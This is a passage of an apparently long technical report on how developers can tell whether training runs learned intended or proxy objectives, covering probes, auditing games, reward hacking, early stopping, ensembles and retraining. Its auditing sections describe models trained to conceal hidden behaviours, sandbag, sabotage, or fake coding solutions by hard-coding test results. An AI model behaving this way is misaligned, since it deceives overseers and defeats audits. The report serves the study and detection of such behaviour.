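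For the MNLI runs, the ordinary score also gave some indication of which cluster a run belonged to. None of the 12 runs in the smaller cluster scored above about 84.2%, so the top scorer came from the larger one. The earlier estimate that luck alone could explain the spread of MNLI scores therefore looks slightly too strong, although Juneja and colleagues used the same validation set to find the clusters and to compute the scores.

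A developer might also be able to identify a run's strategy before training ends, because clusters may show up early. On a third task, recognizing paraphrases, runs near the middle of a cluster stayed in it as training went on, while some near the edge of the smaller cluster drifted towards the larger one. The comparison takes fairly little compute for small models. Comparing all pairs among 100 runs took 114 GPU-hours, so comparing all pairs among ten would take about one.

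However, a barrier doesn't prove that two models behave differently. For example, a network that outputs $w_1 w_2 x$ and should output $x$ is perfect with weights $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$, but halfway between them both weights are zero, so it always outputs zero. Large networks have similar symmetries because reordering their neurons leaves their behaviour unchanged. Juneja and colleagues looked for a reordering that would remove the barriers between their runs and found none, though they may have missed one.

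Runs can also learn different strategies without forming clear clusters. Earlier studies of image classifiers mostly found no barriers between runs fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model. RoBERTa, a version of BERT with longer pre-training, showed no clear clusters either, and it did better on word-overlap pairs.

### Reading a model before fine-tuning

Yang and Park's 278 city models provide a test of whether activations contain information that scores miss. The models had similar pre-training losses but generalized very differently after fine-tuning. Yang and Park took two runs that generalized badly and trained them further to match a good run. Matching the good run's next-token predictions left accuracy on mixed groups of cities at 0.07 after fine-tuning. Accuracy rose to 0.28 and 0.27 when the two runs were instead trained to match its activations in the fifth of six layers, with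 the matching continued during fine-tuning. The good run's activations therefore contained something that mattered for generalization and was missing from its predictions.

Yang and Park used a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to a model's activations, to find good runs in advance. They gave each pre-trained model questions from the new angle task and recorded its activations just before the answer. They then fitted the probe to predict the correct angle, without changing the model's weights, using only questions in which all the cities came from the same group.

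The tenth of runs with the highest probe scores contained 7 of the 15 good runs, compared with 2 in the tenth with the lowest pre-training loss. A developer who fine-tuned five random runs from the probe's top tenth would have an 81% chance of including a good one, compared with 24% for five from all 278. The developer would still need questions about mixed groups to recognize a good run.

The probe was the best of ten measurements that Yang and Park tried on the same runs, so its advantage is probably somewhat overstated. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole result, though, because a random tenth of the runs would contain that many good ones only about once in 2,000 tries. The probe is better for making a shortlist than for ranking. Across all 278 runs, its correlation with generalization was only 0.32, weaker than the −0.41 for pre-training loss.

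The second method limits how far the activations can move during fine-tuning. It adds a penalty to the ordinary loss,

$$\lambda \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\big\lVert h_5(x;\theta) - h_5(x;\theta_{\text{ref}})\big\rVert^2,$$

where $h_5$ is the activation in the fifth layer, $N$ is the number of inputs, and $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ is a recent copy of the model's own weights, replaced at regular intervals. A larger $\lambda$ makes change more costly. In ordinary fine-tuning, a model with a poor internal map of the cities can still learn the training questions by reshaping that map. With the penalty, it struggles to learn them at all.

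The penalty made the in-distribution score a better predictor of generalization. Without the penalty, most runs scored near the maximum on questions about a single group, and this score had a correlation of 0.51 with accuracy on mixed groups. With the penalty, single-group scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.86 and the correlation was 0.67, so the score explained 45% of the variation in generalization, up from 26%. A randomly chosen run that generalized would outscore one that didn't about 95% of the time.

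This looks more practical than the probe as a selection rule. It takes one fine-tuning run per candidate, but it needs only ordinary labelled examples, and the developer doesn't have to know where in the network to look. Deciding how much change to allow is difficult. Yang and Park knew that the new task didn't require a different map, because the cities hadn't moved. If a model does need to learn new concepts, the developer could reject good runs for changing. Too strong a penalty also stopped good runs from generalizing. Yang and Park found suitable strengths by checking accuracy on mixed groups, which a developer without out-of-distribution data couldn't do.

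Neither rule has been properly tested on language models. Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment on the Pythia models, and matching a poor run's deep layers to a good run's usually improved the poor run. But among the ten larger models, the one that generalized best with the penalty scored only 0.30 without it, at the bottom of the range. Which run is best therefore depends on how the developer plans to fine-tune it.

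Both rules also predict whether a model can do a task in new conditions, but a run can have an excellent internal map and still use it for the wrong objective.

### Looking for planted objectives

Researchers studying objectives in language models often train a known objective into a model and see whether auditors can find it. In an auditing game Anthropic ran in 2025, four human teams investigated a model trained to exploit biases in the reward models used for post-training, and to conceal that it was doing so (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). The teams didn't know the objective, but *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found it.

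The result is encouraging, but with only four teams, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 99%. The number of successes also doesn't show how much examining the model's internals helped. The game can't be repeated with the same people because they now know the answer.

AuditBench uses an AI agent instead of human teams and tests many more models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each copy on either documents describing the behaviour or conversations showing it. They then trained it not to confess, with either a weaker or a stronger method, which made 56 models in all. The agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of up to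 ten guesses was correct.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which was behavioural. In this tool, a second model wrote many varied openings, and the audited model continued them as plain text, outside its usual chat format.

Tools that used the model's internals were less helpful. On models planted with documents and given the weaker training against confession, five such tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models planted with conversations, they changed the success rate by less than a point. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by about 3.5 points. The agent could still chat with the model in every case, so the extra information seems to have distracted the agent. One tool altered the model's activations to make it more honest, but the model often confessed to misalignment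 it didn't have, and the success rate with that tool was 22.3%.

The UK's AI Security Institute found the opposite ranking in an auditing game on a different hidden behaviour, sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, were largely ineffective. Probes on the activations were useful, though they were easily confused and missed some cases. The models had learned to perform well only when given a password, and a model that decided for itself when to underperform might be easier to catch. Neither result shows that one type of evidence is always better.

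These success rates also limit how much a clean audit can rule out. Suppose one run in ten has a hidden objective, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If it detects 58% of hidden objectives, a clean result lowers the chance that a run has one from 10% to 4.5%. For the hardest AuditBench models, the average success rate across tools was 22%, and at that rate a clean result would lower it only to 8%.

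The assumption about false alarms is generous. Every AuditBench model had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't show how often the agent would flag a harmless one. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent audited five models, identified the three trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But five models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, and the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment.

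All these success rates come from planted behaviours, which may be easier to find than a proxy that arises during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, whereas a naturally arising objective might be more spread out.

Some evidence comes from behaviours nobody planted. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that also worked from conversations, holding hundreds in parallel to probe a model. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, and it also found unplanted ones in Claude 4, including a tendency for conversations to drift towards spiritual themes. There is no success rate for the unplanted behaviours because nobody knows how many there were to find.

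### Inferring objectives from checkpoints

*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents Obj-Disco, which is also a behavioural method, although it uses saved checkpoints. The method compares the answers that successive checkpoints give to the same prompts, and tries to explain the training reward as a weighted sum of objectives stated in plain English.

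It builds the list one objective at a time:

1. Find prompts where the objectives listed so far explain the reward worst.
2. Show a language model how the answers to those prompts changed during training, and ask it to describe the trend.
3. Choose the description that most improves the explanation of the reward.
4. Keep it if other language models can score answers by it consistently, and if those scores follow a predictable trend across the checkpoints.

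To test this on a problem nobody had planted, the researchers trained a model with a publicly available reward model meant to encourage helpfulness. In 20 of 34 trials (58.8%), Obj-Disco listed at least one objective that a language-model judge considered misaligned. In one trial it listed "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts", with a weight of 0.08, alongside more specific advice at 0.35 and longer answers at 0.27. Asking a language model to propose objectives in one go never produced a misaligned one. Using a fixed list of 15 objectives written by hand produced at least one in 44.1% of trials, but the difference from Obj-Disco's rate could be due to chance.

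The 58.8% isn't comparable with AuditBench's success rates. Nobody knew in advance which objectives the model had learned, and the trials didn't include a reward model known to be harmless, so some flagged objectives could be false alarms.

Obj-Disco is better suited to reward hacking than to goal misgeneralization. It looks for objectives that explain the reward, so it can expose a reward model that favours something unwanted. In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "go right" would explain the reward equally well on levels with the coin at the end, so the method would have no basis for choosing the true description. It also needs access to the reward and to checkpoints from throughout training. With only the first and last models, it found the important misaligned behaviours in one of four trials, compared with three of four with the full sequence.

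A developer could run Obj-Disco on several training runs and compare the lists, but the researchers didn't test whether this would identify the better run.

### Would internal evidence persuade anyone?

Suppose a probe suggests that the top-scoring run is deceptive, but the run has done nothing visibly wrong. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that such evidence is unlikely to persuade the people who would have to take strong and costly action, such as withdrawing a model. Even if the method had good theoretical and experimental support, they couldn't check its results for themselves. The essay concludes that convincing evidence must rest at least partly on behaviour that people can understand.

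The essay also replies to its own objection. A developer can use internal evidence to decide where to look for bad behaviour, then use the behaviour itself as the persuasive evidence. Internal evidence can also help interpret an ambiguous incident, for example by suggesting whether a model that damaged a research project did so deliberately.

In AuditBench, internal evidence directed a search. Some of its models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. On one such model, the agent found this bias in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can label, it found the bias in 8 of 16. The autoencoder showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. The agent's final evidence was the model's answers, which anyone could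 read.

The same tool failed with a model that faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The features pointed to the input and output formats of programming competitions, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Internals weren't essential in the successful case, because two of the behavioural tools found the bias in 15 of 16 attempts.

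Redwood Research warns that with enough optimization, a developer using directed search might find an input that makes almost any model look misaligned. A developer comparing runs should therefore search equally hard for bad behaviour in each one, and try the inputs found for one run on the others.

How strong the evidence must be also depends on the alternative. If two finished runs have the same score and a probe raises doubts about one, even weak evidence is a good enough reason to choose the other, because doing so has almost no downside. If the doubtful run is the only candidate, or leads by several points, rejecting it means more training or a worse product, so a suspicious probe result would probably lead only to more behavioural tests.

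## What can a developer do instead of keeping the top scorer?

A developer who doubts the top scorer can choose a different run, go back to an earlier checkpoint, combine several runs, train again on different data, or keep none of the runs.

### Treat close scores as a tie

If luck could explain the gap between two runs, the developer loses little by ignoring it and choosing on other grounds. One way to do this is as follows:

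1. Score every candidate on the ordinary test, and work out how far apart two equally good runs would typically be.
2. Treat every run within two of those standard errors of the top score as tied.
3. Rank the tied runs by a stress test that played no part in training or in the first ranking.
4. Test the winner again on new stress-test cases, since its first result was probably partly luck.

For two runs that each get a share $p$ of $n$ questions right, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}$. With 1,000 questions and 90% accuracy, that is 1.3 percentage points, so the tie band is 2.7 points wide. Suppose five runs have these results:

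| Run | Ordinary test, 1,000 questions | Stress test, 200 cases |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90.6% | 41% |
| B | 90.1% | 78% |
| C | 89.8% | 83% |
| D | 88.4% | 52% |
| E | 86.2% | 88% |

Runs A to D are tied, and C does best on the stress test. Its lead over A there is far too large to be luck, but its lead over B could be, so the developer could reasonably keep either B or C. C scored 0.8 points lower than A on the ordinary test, but the real gap is probably smaller. If these runs were like Jordan's image classifiers, where real differences made up about 5% of the variance in scores, the expected gap would be 0.04 points.

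When all the runs answer the same questions, the developer can often use a narrower band, because only the questions that one run gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference between their scores. If there are 80 such questions out of 1,000, the standard error of the difference is about 0.9 points.

This method takes no extra training, but it can exclude the best run. Run E did best on the stress test but fell outside the band. If a proxy objective raises the ordinary score, as colour did in Colored MNIST, the runs that learned the intended objective will tend to score like E. The developer then has to decide how much of the ordinary score to give up, which is a separate question from how noisy the score is.

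Fairness researchers have studied this kind of choice. Under US law, a company whose lending, housing or hiring decisions favour one demographic group can be liable if an equally effective method would have treated the groups more evenly. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a developer can almost certainly find a less discriminatory model of similar accuracy with some effort.

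In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) took up to 100 similar models, picked the one with the smallest gap between two groups' selection rates on one set of data, and measured its gap again on another set. On a large income dataset, choosing among 100 decision trees cut the gap by 4.5 percentage points compared with the average candidate. For random forests, which average many decision trees, the gap fell by 1.0 point when the candidates had different samples of the training data and by 0.6 when they differed only in their random seeds. Usefulness to the company also rose slightly for the random forests but fell for a simpler type of model.

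On a much smaller credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, the search had no significant effect. It picked the model that turned out to have the smallest gap at most 1.75% of the time, compared with 1% for a random choice among 100 models. An AI developer using a small stress test could have the same problem.

The width of the band also matters. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, calculated the smallest gap possible at each level of accuracy. On two of three datasets, a model could in principle eliminate the gap while losing less than half a point of accuracy, and on the third while losing slightly more than two points. But they allowed any assignment of decisions to people, including ones that ordinary training might never produce. Picking the fairest of many randomly sampled models gave mixed results.

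They recommend the widest band the company can accept, but warn that the average model in it may score as low as the band allows. A developer who sets a 2-point band should therefore be prepared to lose 2 points. Measurement is also harder for AI developers than for these companies, because the gap between two groups shows up on ordinary applicants, while a proxy objective may show up only on distinguishing inputs.

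### Keep an earlier checkpoint

If the unwanted behaviour appears late in training, an earlier checkpoint may not have it. The developer has usually saved some already, so the main drawback is lost skill. The 8B Tülu 3 model, for example, scored higher on safety after supervised fine-tuning than at the end of training, but its overall score was lower.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for when to stop training if the measured reward only approximates the true one. The paper describes a policy (a way of choosing actions) by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies form a vector $\eta$. If $R$ is the vector of measured rewards, the policy's expected total reward is $J = \eta \cdot R$.

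The rule needs an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the measured and true reward vectors, after removing any part of them that can't affect how policies rank. An angle of zero means that both rewards rank all policies the same way. As training moves from policy $i$ to policy $i+1$, the developer stops at the first step where

$$\frac{J_{i+1}-J_i}{\lVert \eta_{i+1}-\eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R \rVert.$$

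The left side is the gain in measured reward per unit of change in behaviour. If the change is at an angle $\varphi$ from the measured reward, this gain equals $\lVert R \rVert\cos\varphi$. The true reward could be up to $\theta$ from the measured reward, so its angle from the change could be as large as $\varphi+\theta$. If that sum exceeds 90 degrees, which happens exactly when $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$, the next step could lower the true reward. If $\theta$ is 30 degrees, the developer stops when measured reward is rising at less than half the maximum rate.

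Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of states. Stronger optimization eventually lowered the true reward in 19.3% of experiments without the rule and in none with it. But stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule stops training before any possible true reward within the angle could start to fall, so it often stops while the actual one is still rising. The losses tended to be smaller when the training reward was close to the true reward.

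A developer training a large model would have to estimate both $\eta$ and $\theta$. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle $\theta$ by having experts judge the true reward directly. An estimate that is too high only makes training stop too soon, but one that is too low may let the true reward fall as far as it would have without the rule.

The rule also doesn't help against goal misgeneralization. In CoinRun the measured reward was correct, so the angle was zero and the rule would never stop training while reward was still rising, even if the agent was learning to move to the right.

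Other methods check for signs of reward hacking during a run. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a hacking detector to decide when to stop training a seven-billion-parameter model. The resulting model did better than one trained with the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model. GPT-4 both judged the answers and identified hacking, so the results depend heavily on its judgement.

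*EvalStop* (2026) stops a run based on its scores on separate evaluations. In simulation, 98% of the runs it stopped were hacking, and it stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. It hasn't been validated on records of real training. If hacking were rarer, say one run in 100, about 60% of the runs it stopped would be healthy, even if it caught every hacking run.

With all of these methods, a developer who stops when a second score looks good is selecting on that score too, and may keep a model that scores well on both without having learned the right objective. However, choosing among checkpoints selects for a high second score much less strongly than training on it would. Choosing one of 16 checkpoints can make a property at most 16 times as likely as picking one at random would, while training can adjust the weights thousands of times in whatever direction raises the score. The second score is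 therefore still useful unless it shares the first one's mistakes, as it probably would if both came from reward models trained on the same human ratings.

### Combine several runs

A developer can avoid picking a single run by averaging several runs' weights into a model soup, which takes no more compute to run than one model. The Tülu 3 soups scored about the same as the best single runs.

Averaging the weights of several runs is unlikely to remove a proxy objective. It works only if the averaged model is a good one, and averaging BERT runs from different clusters raised the loss. Runs in the same cluster average well, but they tend to share a shortcut, so the averaged model probably has it too.

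An ensemble keeps the models separate and combines their outputs, for example by taking a vote. Ten models cost about ten times as much to run as one. If each of $k$ models has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $r$, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{k}\right).$$

Averaging ten models with independent errors reduces the variance by 90%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the reduction is 45%, and adding more models can't bring it above 50%. Ten CoinRun agents that all go right would vote to go right even on levels where the coin had moved. If some went for the coin instead, the votes would split on those levels, and the developer could use the split as a warning.

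A developer can also score with an ensemble of reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) did this to choose among answers in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a setup like Gao and colleagues'. Taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement between the models, almost eliminated the fall in true quality under best-of-n selection. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it. Ensembles did better when their models were pre-trained with different seeds than when only the fine-tuning seeds differed, but the models still shared some errors.

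Combining reward models doesn't remove the errors they share. Suppose five reward models all overrate flattering answers by two points, and each also makes independent errors with a standard deviation of one point. Averaging their scores cuts the standard deviation of the independent errors to about 0.45 points but leaves the two-point bias unchanged. Taking the lowest score doesn't remove the bias either, because it lowers the scores of flattering and honest answers by the same amount on average.

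### Change the training data and run again

If every run has learned the proxy, the developer needs to change what the next runs are trained on. Langosco and colleagues did this in CoinRun by training a series of agents, each with the coin placed at random in a larger share of levels. Agents trained with a random coin position in 2% of levels (about 2,000 of 100,000) were already much less likely to run past the coin, and larger shares reduced this behavior further.

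They also trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around that corner. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they kept relying on its usual location until the region was quite large. The distinguishing examples may therefore need to be varied as well as numerous.

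The share of distinguishing levels that worked in CoinRun isn't enough in every environment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three simpler grid worlds, varying the share from 0.001% to 10%. In one, where the agent had to find cheese that usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough. In the other two, ordinary training produced agents that followed the proxy until the share reached about 10%.

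When distinguishing levels are rare, a developer can search for them during training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this by using regret, the gap between the best possible reward on a level and what the agent actually gets:

$$G(\pi;\text{level}) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\text{level}) - V(\pi;\text{level}),$$

where $V$ is the expected reward of a policy on that level. An agent that heads for the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't. In minimax-regret training, a second program, the adversary, looks for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. The developer doesn't have to know what the proxy is.

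In theory this works however rare the distinguishing levels are, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. If the agent's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ on its worst level, its average regret is at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture of levels. An agent that does badly whenever the cheese moves can't meet that condition when $\varepsilon$ is small.

In practice, the adversary has to find those levels and estimate regret correctly. One version only replayed levels already seen in training, while a stronger version also made small edits to them. When the cheese was usually in the corner, every regret-based method worked with 1% distinguishing levels, while ordinary training needed about 10%. When given the exact best possible reward for each level, the stronger adversary worked in all three grid worlds at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels that the researchers tried.

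A developer would seldom know that reward, so the practical alternative was to use the highest reward the agent had ever earned on a level. This failed badly in a game where the agent collects keys to open chests. The distinguishing levels had few chests, so the agent rarely did well there by luck, and the method underestimated the possible reward. With this estimate, the stronger adversary produced worse agents than ordinary training did.

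When there were no distinguishing levels to start with, the stronger adversary succeeded only if its edits could create some. The method also assumes that the reward is correct on unusual levels. If the agent can hack the reward on some of those levels, searching for high regret could lead to training on them.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried changing the reward in *CoinRun* instead of asking for many new labels. Their ACE agent trained on ordinary levels, then explored 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward. Their algorithm compared what the agent saw there with the rewarded situations from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person looked at an image representing each and picked the coin. The agent then trained on the new levels for another 100,000 steps, using its own estimate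 of that reward.

On 50,000 test levels with moved coins, ACE got the coin 71.7% of the time, compared with 59.1% for an ordinary agent and 55.5% for a simple program that kept moving right and jumping at random. A version of ACE that pursued the average of both rewards, without asking anyone, reached 65.4%. The 100,000 extra training steps are unlikely to explain the improvement, since they amount to only 0.05% of the original training.

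ACE still missed more than a quarter of the coins, and Armstrong and colleagues don't say how many a perfect player could get. The algorithm is proprietary, so the result is hard to check. ACE also needed levels with moved coins and a person to recognize the right goal in a picture. Both requirements would be harder to meet for a language model working on long tasks.

All these methods require more training. Langosco and colleagues' agents took about 30 GPU-hours per run to train. The developer also needs some distinguishing inputs that weren't used in training, to test whether the change worked.

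### Keep none of them

Sometimes every candidate is worse than having no new model. Suppose the developer gains $b$ by releasing a run that learned the intended objective and loses $h$ by releasing one that learned a proxy, both compared with keeping the current model. If the best candidate has a probability $p$ of having the intended objective, releasing it is worthwhile only when

$$p\,b > (1-p)\,h, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{h}{b+h}.$$

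If the harm would be nine times the benefit, the developer needs to be more than 90% sure that a run is aligned. A run with an even chance of being aligned, like those that passed the test in the earlier example, falls far short. A developer with a good existing model gives up less by waiting. For instance, OpenAI still had the previous model to offer when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

Whether to train again is a separate decision. Let $c$ be the cost of another run, $s$ the chance that it will be good enough to release, and $W$ what such a run would be worth. Another attempt pays if

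$$s\,W > c.$$

At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, training a CoinRun agent costs about $60, and one round of fine-tuning the 70B Tülu 3 model costs about $6,400. If another attempt has a 10% chance of success, it is worthwhile when a good run is worth more than $600 for CoinRun or $64,000 for Tülu 3. In making this decision, the developer should ignore money already spent on failed runs but consider what they learned about the recipe from those runs.

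Suppose a good run is worth 30 times what a run costs, so another attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 3.3%. If each run independently has a 10% chance, the developer should keep going until one succeeds. But suppose, as in an earlier example, there is a 20% chance that half the recipe's runs are good and an 80% chance that none are. The first run still has a 10% chance of being good. If a perfect test rejects it, the second run's chance falls to 5.6%, and if that run is rejected too, the third's falls to 2.9%. The developer should give up on this recipe after two failures, because a third attempt would be below the 3.3% threshold.

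If the fault arose in post-training, the developer can keep the pre-trained model and change only the later stages. This would seldom have fixed a bad run in Yang and Park's experiment, where most of the variation came from pre-training. Pre-training is expensive to repeat, so large developers may be most reluctant to discard a model when further post-training is least likely to fix it.
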